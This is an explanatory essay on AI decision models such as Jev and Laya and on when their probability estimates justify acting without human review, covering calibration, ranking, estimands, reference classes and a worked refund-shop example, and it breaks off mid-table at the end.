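# When a model's probability estimate can justify acting without human review

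## What a decision model's probability says

A decision model is a machine-learning model that chooses among a list of answers it is given. A program sends it the material to judge, a question and the possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer but writes no text. Companies use decision models to route support tickets, classify documents and screen the actions of other AI systems. Some let the program act alone when one answer's probability is high and pass the other cases to a person. Most commercial decision models date from the autumn of 2026, after a start-up, TypeSafe AI, released a model called Jev.

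Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer on a website about these models, reproduces a typical exchange. A customer wrote that a third payout in one week had bounced with an error code, and that two contractors expected their money by Friday. The program used Jev to choose whether the billing, technical, account or sales team should take the ticket. Jev returned "billing", with a probability of 0.97. In the same call, which took under half a second, it gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund.

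The 0.97 may justify moving the ticket to the billing queue, which is easy to undo, but paying out money on the same number would need more justification. Even the routing is less certain than it looks, because the technical team's description covered error messages in the product, and this customer quotes one. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, considers this exact output, "billing, 0.97", and argues that a probability supports a statement about groups of decisions, not about any single one. Where the number comes from partly determines which group the statement covers and how anyone would know that it is true of that group.

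### From a list of options to a probability

The material to judge goes by the name of the state: an email, a customer record, a log. With it come an instruction and the options, each usually with a short definition. The model computes a score $z_j$ for every option $j$ and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

The results are never negative and always add up to one. The temperature, $T$, is a setting that spreads the probabilities out or sharpens them. Suppose billing scores 4 and the other three teams score 0, −1 and −2. Billing's probability is 0.97 at $T = 1$ and 0.79 at $T = 2$, even though the ticket, the scores and the ranking of the teams are the same.

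Laya, a model that Convai Innovations released for anyone to download, shows one way to get the scores. It places a marker in front of each option and runs the question, options and state together through an encoder (a network that reads a whole text at once, in both directions). A small scoring network then scores each option from the encoder's output at its marker. All options share that network, so the caller can list three or thirty. *Maya a1* (2026), which examines Laya's published file, counts 421 million parameters, 93.7% of them in the encoder and 0.2% in the scoring network. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports that the temperatures come from a table, with values of about 1.98 for a yes/no question and 1.76 for a choice among three to five options. According to Laya's documentation, users should treat the resulting confidence as uncalibrated.

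Other open models start from an ordinary language model. They map each option to a token, a unit of text such as a letter or a word, and read the scores the language model gives those tokens at the end of the prompt. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes this method. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, size or training data, so nobody outside the company can say which method Jev uses.

An ordinary classifier, such as a spam filter, learns a fixed set of categories in training, so adding one requires retraining. A decision model receives its categories with each request. A large language model can also take new categories, but it writes its answer one token at a time. If the caller asks for a confidence, the model writes a figure such as "95%" as more text, and training it to predict the next word or to please human raters does not require that figure to match how often the answer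 is right. A caller with access to the token probabilities can do better by using them, which is close to what the open decision models do.

*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) traces the interface to fill-in-the-blank classification, yes/no models that re-sort search results, and small encoders that accepted labels at run time years earlier. Declining to decide when confidence is low is an even older practice, which Brom dates to a rule that Chow published in 1970. The vendors say they add training aimed at the probabilities themselves. Laya's reward uses strictly proper scoring rules, which give a model its best expected score only when it outputs the true probabilities. Brom notes that this is a property of the training objective and does not guarantee anything about the trained model.

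The closed list guarantees that the model's answer is always on it. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, advertises this as a model that "can't" hallucinate. But *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds for any input and any weights, so a record of zero invalid answers is not evidence that the answers are good. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found Laya's verdicts on several judging tasks valid and fast but uninformative. The list may also omit the right answer. If the bounced payout is a case for a fraud team and the caller has not listed one, the probabilities of the four listed teams still sum to 1, and billing may well come out at 0.97. A caller who anticipates this can add "none of these" to the list.

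Vendors use "confidence" for different functions of the same probabilities, so anyone setting a threshold needs to check which function a field reports. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to billing and 0.01 to each of the other three teams. Jev's confidence field rescales the top probability so that an even split counts as zero, which gives 0.96. Laya's measures how concentrated the whole distribution is, which gives 0.88. A program that acts at 0.90 would act on Jev's value but not on Laya's. With three or more options, the two measures can also rank a pair of cases in opposite orders. Below, confidence means the probability of the most probable option.

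### The products and the case for them

Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, announced Jev in a post dated 14 September 2026. The company calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast thinking. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, preferred "decision model", a name he credits to Maggie Appleton, and that name has spread. Jev takes three kinds of question: a choice among named options, a score on an ordered scale, and a yes/no question that TypeSafe calls a Noul, short for Bernoulli. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the model evaluates every question in a call separately against the same state, so one answer cannot influence another.

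Imitations and research papers appeared within days. Tang and Zheng found 28 papers posted between 19 and 24 September. Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef followed. OpenAI opened a beta of its Decisions API, which has the same three question types as Jev, on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). By 13 October Microsoft also had a competitor, Microsoft-Decision-1, built on an open model of 9 billion parameters and priced the same as Jev (Smith, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, 2026). TypeSafe has since released Jev 1.14.0.

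In the launch post, Almeida argues for the whole class of models on the grounds that a model that does a task correctly 95% of the time but "doesn't say when it's in the 5%" cannot automate that task. If a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and nothing marks them, a person has to reread all 1,000 to catch them, and the model has saved no work. If 40 of those errors are among the 200 cases with the lowest confidence, a person can read just those 200 and correct the 40. The 800 unread cases then contain 10 errors, an accuracy of 98.75%. The model still makes the same 50 errors, so the gain comes entirely from knowing which cases to check.

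Firms already use a model's confidence to decide which cases people review. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a news summary, quotes a manager at Box, a document-storage company, who describes classifying business documents automatically and sending the lower-confidence ones to reviewers. The evaluation behind the remark covered 30 insurance certificates, too few to distinguish 95% accuracy from 99%.

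The argument is sound, I think most readers would grant, only with two additions.

Where an error does almost no harm, a model that is right 95% of the time can run unattended without a confidence signal. Otherwise, the signal has to work on the operator's own cases, which a vendor cannot promise in advance. Almeida's post also explains "calibrated" as higher confidence meaning higher accuracy, which is a useful property but not calibration.

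### Calibration, ranking and coverage

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so 90% of the answers it gives at 0.9 are correct. Ranking ability is how well a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. The table shows two imaginary models that make the same choices on ten tickets, six right and four wrong, and differ only in their confidence.

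| Ticket | Choice | Confidence, graded model | Confidence, flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | right | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | right | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | right | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 6 | right | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 7 | right | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The graded model is calibrated on these tickets because four of its five answers at 0.8 are right, as are two of its five at 0.4. If the program acts alone only when the model's confidence is at least 0.8, then 0.8 is the threshold. The five tickets at or above the threshold are accepted cases, and the five below it, which go to a person, are escalated cases. Coverage, the share of all cases that the program accepts, is 50%. Accepted-case accuracy, the share of accepted cases decided correctly, is 80%, compared with 60% accuracy across all ten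 tickets.

The flat model is also calibrated, because it gives every ticket a probability of 0.6, which is its base rate, or how often it is right overall. But this doesn't help the operator decide which tickets to read. A threshold at or below 0.6 accepts all of the model's decisions, including the wrong ones, and any higher threshold accepts none.

AUROC, the usual measure of ranking ability, shows the difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The graded model orders 12 correctly, ties on 10 and reverses 2, so its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The flat model ties on all 24, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

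The opposite failure is also possible. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) imagine a model that looks for failures in conversation logs and gives every failed log 0.40 and every sound one 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate the two perfectly, but the default of 0.50 catches no failures. An operator can fix this model by using some labelled cases to choose a better threshold, which would not work for the flat model.

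If a model is calibrated, its accuracy on accepted cases equals their average confidence, not the threshold. A threshold of 0.90 may therefore give 97% accuracy when most accepted cases lie well above it, or barely 91% when most lie just above it. If the model is not calibrated, the threshold only determines which cases are accepted, and their accuracy could be anything.

### Ten thousand refund requests

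A hypothetical online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month. For each request, a decision model gets the customer's message and the order record, and chooses between "grant" and "refuse". A wrong automatic decision costs the shop 50 euros on average. A review by an employee costs 5 euros and is assumed, for simplicity, to be always right. At the shop's chosen threshold, the program accepts 6,000 requests and escalates the other 4,000 to an employee. "Accepts" means that the program decides alone, whether it grants or refuses the refund.

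Reviewing every request would cost 50,000 euros a month. Reviewing only the 4,000 costs 20,000, which saves 30,000. Running the model adds just 42 US cents for 10,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each, at Jev's launch price of 4.2 cents per million input tokens. But errors among the 6,000 requests that no employee sees reduce the saving. They cost 3,000 euros if 1% of those decisions are wrong, and 24,000 euros, most of the saving, if 8% are wrong. The shop cannot tell the error rate from the model's replies. To find it, and to justify acting on the result, the shop has to settle several questions, each of which depends on the ones before it.

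1. What is the number a probability of? That the request meets the written policy, that an experienced employee would grant it, and that the customer is telling the truth are different things.
2. Over which requests should the stated frequency hold: all 10,000, or also the expensive ones, or those in Portuguese, taken separately?
3. On labelled requests from this shop, do the probabilities match the outcomes, and do the wrong decisions collect at the low end?
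4. Given 50 euros for an error and 5 for a review, at what confidence should the program stop asking?
5. The shop will have measured accuracy on a few hundred or a few thousand requests. How much worse could it be on the rest?
6. Will the figure survive a new product line, a wave of fraud or a new version of the model?
7. Who checks the 6,000 afterwards, and how many of them, when nobody looked at them the first time?
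8. May a program refuse a customer without any person involved, however accurate it is?

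## Choosing the quantity to estimate

The shop's model returns a probability but not the event it refers to. Statisticians use the term "estimand" for the exact quantity that a number should estimate. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) introduces decision models with the example of a customer whose parcel arrived damaged. When the question is what the agent should do next, the desired output is 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalation and 0.04 for asking for more information. The 0.64 could be the share of annotators who would pick "refund" or the share of such cases in which a refund turns out best, and the example is consistent with both.

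Training settles it in part. GLiDE, a family of open decision models, learns from labelled examples and from the probabilities that other models, its "teachers", gave for the same questions. The training loss puts a weight of 0.3 on the label and 0.7 on the teachers, and it is smallest when the output for option $k$ is

$$p_k = 0.3\,P(\text{label}=k \mid x) + 0.7\,q_k,$$

where $x$ is the input and $q_k$ is the teachers' probability. If annotators choose "refund" in 80% of such cases and the teachers give it 0.60, the ideal output is 0.66, which is not the frequency of any event. GLiDE's final training stage weights the teachers by how well they fit the labels, so the two parts should usually lie closer together than that. But even a perfect fit would only make the number a forecast of the label. "A dataset does not determine its own estimand", as *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a textbook,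 puts it, so the operator has to choose one.

### One request, four probabilities

Suppose a customer asks the shop to take back an unworn jacket that cost 60 euros. According to the order record, the jacket arrived 33 days ago, but the written policy allows returns for 30 days. The customer writes that the parcel spent four of those days at a pick-up point. Four probabilities, with values invented for this example, are relevant to the decision.

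| Event | Probability | Action it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator who applies the policy to the order record labels the request "refuse" | 0.95 | Refuse |
| An experienced employee, who can track the parcel and make exceptions, would refuse | 0.20 | Escalate, because neither answer is close to certain |
| The customer buys again within a year | 0.87 | Refuse, because the customer will probably stay anyway |
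| Granting the refund leaves the shop better off than refusing it | 0.40 to 0.45 | Grant |

The last two rows come from the same customers. Suppose the shop once granted or refused such requests at random, and 95% of customers bought again after a refund but only 55% after a refusal. If employees normally grant 80% of these requests, regardless of the customer's loyalty, the overall share who buy again is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87. Granting a request costs the shop 20 euros after it resells the jacket, and a customer who buys again brings in 100 euros of profit. Granting is therefore worth 75 euros on average, and refusing is worth 55 euros.

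Granting the refund is the better choice here, even though it probably makes no difference to this customer. It turns a lost customer into a returning one in 40% to 45% of cases. The trial can only give a range for this probability because the shop can never both grant and refuse the same request. The gain when a refund works is four times the cost when it does not, so a shop that granted refunds only when the probability exceeded one half would wrongly refuse this request.

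The annotator and the employee differ because they have different evidence and powers. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) treats an annotation as a measurement that can disagree with another because of an annotator's mistake, ambiguous evidence, unclear labelling rules or a document that contradicts itself. Better annotators would reduce only the mistakes.

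The probability that an employee would confirm the decision also differs from the probability that an employee would make the same decision, because someone who sees the model's answer first may go along with it. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) cites a mammography experiment in which suggestions presented as coming from an AI influenced radiologists even when the suggestions were wrong. A shop that wants its employees' own judgement has to hide the model's answer from them.

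Many US health systems used an algorithm to decide which patients needed extra care. It predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for their need, because billing records contain costs but not need. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm looked well calibrated for both Black and white patients when evaluators compared its predictions with costs. But Black patients incurred lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, and comparing the predictions with more direct measures of health revealed large racial disparities. A calibration test uses the same labels as the model, so it cannot reveal that the labels measure the wrong thing.

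### From the most likely label to the risk

Sometimes the decision depends on an event that is not among the model's options at all. Humpherys and Jones imagine a patient with chest discomfort, for whom a model gives reflux a probability of 0.52. Reflux is the most likely diagnosis and is almost harmless. What the doctor needs, though, is the risk that this patient dies or has a cardiac arrest within 30 days. Let $X$ be the patient's information, $E$ the true diagnosis and $A$ the bad outcome. By the law of total probability,

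$$P(A \mid X=x) = \sum_i P(A \mid E=i, X=x)\, P(E=i \mid X=x).$$

The doctor does not have these exact terms. The model supplies a probability $q_i$ for each diagnosis, and medical statistics supply $r_i$, the risk among patients with diagnosis $i$. The sum of the products $q_i r_i$ equals the patient's risk if the model's probabilities are correct and if, given the diagnosis, the patient's other details provide no further information about the outcome. The numbers below are hypothetical.

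| Diagnosis | Probability $q_i$ | 30-day risk $r_i$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 0.52 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Muscle or bone pain | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.0270 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.0080 |
| Aortic dissection | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.0200 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0557 |

The patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest is 5.57%, more than fifty times the 0.1% for someone who actually has reflux. Of 1,000 patients with this output, about 56 would die or have a cardiac arrest, and 20 of those would have an aortic dissection, which the model gave a probability of only 4%.

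Calibration does not guarantee that the assumption about the patient's other details holds. A patient with an embolism and collapsing blood pressure is in more danger than the average embolism patient. Humpherys and Jones show that when risk varies like this within a diagnosis, the weighted sum can be further from the truth than the risk of the leading diagnosis alone. Operators who have outcome data should therefore compare the sum with what happened to patients who received each output.

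The shop has the same problem if it asks the model why a customer wants a refund and grants the request automatically when the top answer is "damaged in transit". Suppose a refund costs nothing extra if the goods were damaged, 2 euros if the customer ordered the wrong size and 60 euros if the claim is false. If the model assigns 0.70 to damage and 0.30 to wrong size, the expected extra cost is 0.60 euros. If the 0.30 is on a false claim instead, the expected extra cost is 18 euros. A threshold on the top probability would treat the two requests alike, because that probability is 0.70 in both cases.

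### Predicting an outcome and changing it

The risks in the chest-pain table apply to patients who receive the usual care. If the model's output changes that care, the risks change too. *From algorithms to action* (2022) points out that medical outcome models in general estimate the chance of an outcome if doctors keep treating patients as they did before.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) gives an example in which a hospital uses past records to predict six-month survival from the growth rate of a tumour, then stops treating fast-growing tumours because those patients have poor prospects. These are also the patients whom treatment helps most. Without it they die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model still appears to rank patients well. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that the new policy works.

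The effect of an action is the difference between a person's outcome with the action and the same person's outcome without it, usually written $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Nobody observes both outcomes. Liu and colleagues contrast an umbrella with a drug to explain when a prediction is enough. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs the chance of rain, because carrying it does not affect the weather and its benefit is known. A doctor choosing a drug needs to know how the patient would do with it and without it.

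Whether a refund request meets the written policy doesn't depend on what the shop does, so the shop only needs to predict the answer. Whether the customer will buy again may depend on the refund, so the shop needs to estimate the refund's effect. Predicting which customers will leave could still help if those most likely to leave were also the ones a refund would persuade to stay, but the shop would have to check this. Liu and colleagues review a US programme that required unemployed people to use job services if a model expected them to draw benefits the longest. The predicted length of unemployment was largely unrelated to how much the services helped.

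The decision determines how precisely the shop must know the effects. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) notes that a score only has to rank people correctly when the task is to pick those who benefit most. A correct ranking would be enough for a shop with 500 goodwill vouchers to hand out. If every voucher has to pay for itself, the score must identify the customers for whom the effect exceeds the voucher's cost, which is harder.

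### Outcomes that past decisions hide

A lender that refuses an application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the same difficulty with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns only if the judge releases them. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied this problem as verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. In each case, an evaluator who measures accuracy on the observed outcomes is measuring it only for the people whom earlier decision-makers selected.

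Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences between accepted and refused applicants. But *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that such decisions probably also depend on private information missing from the data. Credit analysts have tried to infer how refused applicants would have repaid from how accepted applicants did, which is called reject inference. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a test in which the central assumption of reject inference held only under narrow conditions.

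A more reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. If a program accepts a case with a known probability $e$, it can weight each observed outcome by $1/e$, and the weighted average is an unbiased estimate for all the cases. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) notes that a program knows these probabilities exactly when it assigns them itself. Suppose 200 applicants score below a lender's cut-off, and the lender gives each a one-in-ten chance of a loan. If 20 receive loans and 12 of them repay, each repayment counts ten times, so the estimate is that about 120 of the 200 would have repaid. Weighting cannot help with a group that has no chance of acceptance, because none of its outcomes are observed.

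Such experiments cost money, and few courts would release defendants by lottery. For 5 euros, the shop can have an employee judge any request, including one it has refused, but it cannot pay to learn what a refused customer would have done after a refund. This is a practical reason to choose the employee's decision as the estimand. The shop still has to pay for judgements on some requests that were not escalated, because employees normally see only the escalated ones.

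### Fields, documents and chains of steps

The probability that one field of a form is correct is a poor guide to whether the whole form is correct. If a model reads each of 20 fields correctly with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole form is correct is $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82. To reach 0.99 for the form, each field would need about 0.9995. If the errors are not independent, the probability for the form could be anywhere from 0.80, if no form ever has more than one error, to 0.99, if all 20 fields are always wrong together. Lonkar therefore recommends testing confidence at the level where the operator uses it.

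An average error rate also depends on the unit. If one document has two fields, one of them wrong, and another has 98 fields, all correct, the error rate across all fields is 1%. The average of the two documents' error rates is 25%, and half of the documents contain an error. A vendor could truthfully report any of these figures.

This problem arises whenever a program puts several questions to a decision model in one call. Allahyar and colleagues explain that GLiDE returns a separate probability for each question but no joint probability for the set. Jev also evaluates its questions separately. Suppose the shop asks whether the item belongs to the order, whether the request is in time and whether the policy covers the damage, and gets 0.95 for each "yes". The chance that all three are true could be as low as 0.85. If a refund requires all three, the shop should ask one question about the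 whole request.

In a chain of steps, the probability estimated at a later step is usually conditional on the earlier steps being correct. Suppose a program reads the delivery date from a scan correctly 90% of the time, and a decision model then judges the request correctly in 97% of cases when the date is right and 50% when it is wrong. The chain is right in 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 92.3% of cases, even if the decision model outputs 0.97 every time.

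### When the evidence does not settle the question

An incomplete list of options also distorts any risk calculated from it. Humpherys and Jones give the example of an insurer that receives only the probabilities of the chest-pain patient's two benign diagnoses, which total 70%. If the insurer's software rescales them to 100%, it calculates the patient's risk as 0.1%, and the insurer refuses to pay for a scan. If the doctor's office had also reported that the remaining 30% was for conditions with risks between 10% and 50%, the insurer could have calculated that the patient's risk was between 3.1% and 15.1%.

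Forcing a yes-or-no answer can also hide missing evidence. Suppose a customer reports that a parcel arrived empty, and the model estimates a 0.50 probability that the claim is true. The file might be complete and half of such claims true, or the file might lack both a photo and the parcel's weight. Asking for a photo would probably help only in the second case, but the shop can't tell from the 0.50 which case it faces. The shop can add an option such as "the file does not settle this", but it has to test whether the model chooses that option when it should.

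The wording of an "I don't know" option matters because the answer can describe either the model's knowledge or the file's contents. On knowledge questions, GLiDE's training bases the target for "I don't know" on the model's own earlier confidence, so the probability of that answer reflects what the model knows. Lonkar asks for separate entries for missing, illegible and inapplicable information, since each requires a different response.

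Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, argues that Jev's choice questions hide an unresolved state of this kind. The evidence comes from 365 true-or-false items whose exact probabilities follow from the information given, such as the chance of drawing one kind of object from a known mixture. Jev's answers differed from the true probability by an average of 0.08 when the items were asked as yes/no questions, and 0.24 when they offered a choice between "True" and "False". Porcedda could explain much of the distortion by supposing that Jev divides its probability among true, false and unresolved, then drops the unresolved part and rescales the rest.

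In Porcedda's worked example, the loss is 100 for a wrong action, 45 for passing the case to a person, and 0 for a correct action. Jev's choice question returns 0.632 for "True". The fitted correction turns this into 0.400 true, 0.233 false and 0.367 unresolved. Dropping the unresolved part gives 0.400/0.633, which is the original 0.632. If the unresolved part could belong to either answer, the probability of "True" lies between 0.400 and 0.767.

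| Probability of "True" | Expected cost of acting as if true | Expected cost of acting as if false | Cost of deferring | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.632, as returned | 36.8 | 63.2 | 45 | Act as if true |
| 0.400, after correction | 60.0 | 40.0 | 45 | Act as if false |
| 0.400 to 0.767, worst case | 60.0 | 76.7 | 45 | Defer |

The same reply leads the operator to act, to do the opposite, or to send the case to a person, depending on what the operator takes the number to mean. Sending it to a person also depends on using a rule that considers only the worst case. An operator who instead used the middle of the interval, about 0.58, would expect a loss of about 42 from acting as if the statement were true, and would act.

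The example illustrates the effect of an unresolved state, but it is weaker evidence that Jev has one. Porcedda describes the three-part account as a fit to Jev's outputs and does not claim to have found Jev's internal workings. The fitted unresolved share averaged 0.29 even though every item contained enough information to calculate the exact probability, so that share cannot have measured missing evidence on these items.

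### Writing the estimand down

Most of these confusions disappear once the operator writes out the estimand. *Risk-based decision making* (2023), a guide to medical prediction, recommends specifying the population, the moment of use, the outcome and its time horizon, and the information on which the prediction is based. Humpherys and Jones also ask how the reference label is produced and what course of care is assumed in defining the outcome. The table adds the unit and the handling of missing evidence, and shows entries the shop might make.

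| Item | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An experienced employee would make the same decision, grant or refuse, as the model |
| How the label comes about | The employee reads the full file, can track the parcel and does not see the model's answer |
| Unit | One whole request, even if it covers several items |
| Group of cases | All refund requests that reach the shop in a month, each counted once |
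| Moment and information | On arrival of the request, from the customer's message and the order record |
| Time horizon | None; an estimand about repeat purchases would need one, such as 12 months |
| Assumed action | None, because the employee's judgement does not depend on what the program does |
| Missing evidence | A third option, "the file does not settle this", which always sends the request to an employee |
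| Not claimed | That the customer is honest, or that granting the refund pays |

With these entries, the shop can check whether a reply of "grant, 0.97" is accurate. The reply means that an employee who had not seen it would also grant 97% of the requests that receive it.

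## Choosing the reference class

A frequency of 97% describes a group of cases, and the shop named the widest group it could, every refund request that arrives in a month. Narrower groups may have different frequencies. Suppose a customer writes in Portuguese to return a 400-euro coat, and the model returns "grant, 0.97". Among the shop's labelled requests with that reply, an employee would also have granted 97% overall, 88% of those in Portuguese and 99% of those for goods above 200 euros. Only two labelled requests were both in Portuguese and for goods above 200 euros. This request belongs to all of these groups, and each suggests a different probability.

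Philosophers call this the reference class problem, a name that goes back to Hans Reichenbach. He advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That doesn't help with the coat, because neither "in Portuguese" nor "above 200 euros" contains the other, and two cases are too few for reliable statistics on the overlap. In such cases, Reichenbach thought the only way forward was to learn more about the overlap.

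Sometimes the totals already contain that information. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell a well-known puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts present paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he sneaked in looks like 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is treated as a spectator, a scout or a Canadian. But these numbers imply that he paid. Only 10 people paid, so the nine scouts and two Canadians who paid must include someone who is both, and only Alfred is. If 11 people had paid, the totals would not determine whether Alfred was one of them.

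More data cannot solve the problem completely, because a class that matches the coat request in every respect contains only that request. Finite data are therefore never enough to determine an individual's own probability, if there is such a thing. Training a model does not avoid the difficulty either. As Roth and Tolbert point out, a model in effect finds the groupings automatically, and equally accurate neural networks often make different predictions for the same person.

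Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), separates a metaphysical question from an epistemological one. The metaphysical question is what an event's unconditional probability is. Hájek answers that a probability is always the probability of something given something else, so 88% given Portuguese and 99% given expensive goods can both be true. The epistemological question is which of these probabilities should guide belief and action. Hájek concedes that this question remains, and it is the one the shop faces.

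### What remains of the problem

Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem shrinks when a model makes many predictions. Two models can match the observed frequency in every group anyone has checked and still disagree widely about many cases, but more labels will resolve the disagreement. Suppose that on 500 requests for sale goods, one model gives "grant" an average probability of 0.90 and another gives it 0.70. Those 500 requests form a new group to check. If employees grant 72% of them, the first model is wrong about this group, and lowering its probabilities there by 0.18 makes it more accurate. Any other result would also count against at least one model, since every frequency is at least 0.10 away from one of the two averages.

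Each repair lowers the model's squared error, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes. That error cannot fall below zero, so the repairs eventually end, and by then the two models rarely disagree by much. If the models start with a squared error of at most 0.1 and should end within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases, Roth and Tolbert put the number of labelled cases needed at up to 34,000, ignoring constant factors. At 5 euros a label, that would cost the shop 170,000 euros and use up more than three months of requests. Roth and Tolbert also acknowledge that their result does not solve the problem of the single case. For example, two models can agree on 0.97 for the coat because neither uses the detail that matters.

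Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues against the common claim that a risk score calibrated within each racial group "means the same thing" for a Black person and a white person. Hu imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people from eight groups, formed by race, age and sex. One of the people with this score is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman.

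| Group to which Emily belongs | Share with the outcome, among those who score 8 |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| White people aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The algorithm is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but a reader of the score still doesn't know what to believe about Emily. Checking calibration by sex as well would reveal this discrepancy, but Emily belongs to many other groups. Hu argues that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in all of them, because one can always group together the cases that an imperfect predictor gets wrong. An operator couldn't use that group, because its members can be identified only once the outcomes are known. But the discrepancy in the table doesn't depend on such a group, since Emily's sex was on record from the start.

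*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) denies that there is a reference class problem. It treats every probability as the output of a method that selects some features of a case and turns them into a number. These numbers are meant to forecast how many events will occur in a set of cases, and they are calibrated on that set if their sum equals the number that do occur. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so a person should choose one that is expected to be calibrated on the sets of interest.

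Höltgen also explains which sets those are. A forecast of how many errors will occur, but not which, is enough only if every error matters equally. Suppose the program accepts 1,000 requests at an average confidence of 0.97 and gets 30 wrong, as forecast. An error costs 20 euros on the 900 cheap items and 320 euros on the 100 expensive ones, which averages the 50 euros assumed so far. The shop loses 1,500 euros if 27 errors fall on cheap items and 3 on expensive ones, but 6,600 euros if 10 fall on cheap items and 20 on expensive ones. The model is calibrated on the 1,000 requests as a whole in both cases, but it has to be calibrated on cheap and expensive items separately to forecast the loss.

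None of these authors thinks that data can reveal Emily's own probability, but they disagree about whether anything is missing without it. For Roth and Tolbert, individual probabilities are an ideal that estimates approach through repeated corrections, and what the estimates still miss about the single case is real but limited. Hu focuses on what they miss, because people defend calibrated scores as fair to the person scored. Höltgen thinks nothing is missing. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on statistics about women with the same gene mutation. Höltgen holds that she could rightly treat this as her own risk, provided she understood that it depended on the method.

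Höltgen's answer turns Hájek's epistemological question into a practical one, because someone still has to decide which sets are of interest. This helps a shop that makes thousands of decisions a month and bears their total cost, because the shop knows its own costs. It helps much less with a rare and grave decision. Höltgen concedes that we can't expect calibration on a handful of such decisions, and suggests more caution with them. Whether a frequency is a good enough reason to refuse a particular customer is also partly a question of fairness, which choosing a group can't settle.

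### A model that has never seen the shop's data

Calibration depends on the cases as well as the model. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) applies this point to Jev, a model that works without any data from its user. Two companies may define spam identically but receive different mixes of email. Jev gives both the same probability for the same message and question, so that probability may be right for one company and wrong for the other.

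A calculation shows how large the difference can be. Let employees grant a share $\pi_A$ of requests at shop A and $\pi_B$ at shop B, and suppose that the requests they grant look alike at both shops, as do those they refuse. If $p_A$ is the correct probability of "grant" for some message at shop A, then Bayes' theorem gives the correct probability at shop B:

$$\frac{p_B}{1-p_B} = \frac{p_A}{1-p_A} \times \frac{\pi_B/(1-\pi_B)}{\pi_A/(1-\pi_A)}$$

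With $\pi_A$ = 0.80, $\pi_B$ = 0.50 and $p_A$ = 0.95, the odds fall from 19 for shop A to 4.75 for shop B, so $p_B$ is 0.83. If a model returns 0.95 to both shops, its estimate is correct for A but too high for B.

Molas's title is a little stronger than the argument, which only rules out a general promise of calibration from the vendor. Errors on different messages can cancel, so a model may happen to be calibrated for a company it knows nothing about. Writing the shop's usual grant rate into the request may not correct the model's estimates. Molas passes on an example in which Jev put the chance of heads at 0.92 for a coin described as fair. It is safer to measure calibration on the shop's own labelled requests, and Molas thinks a few hundred can be enough for an overall correction.

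### How an average hides a segment

Correcting a model's probability estimates overall can still leave them badly wrong for one segment. For example, a program could be right on 97% of the 6,000 requests it accepts but much less accurate on the 5% of those requests that are in Portuguese.

| Accepted requests | Number | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
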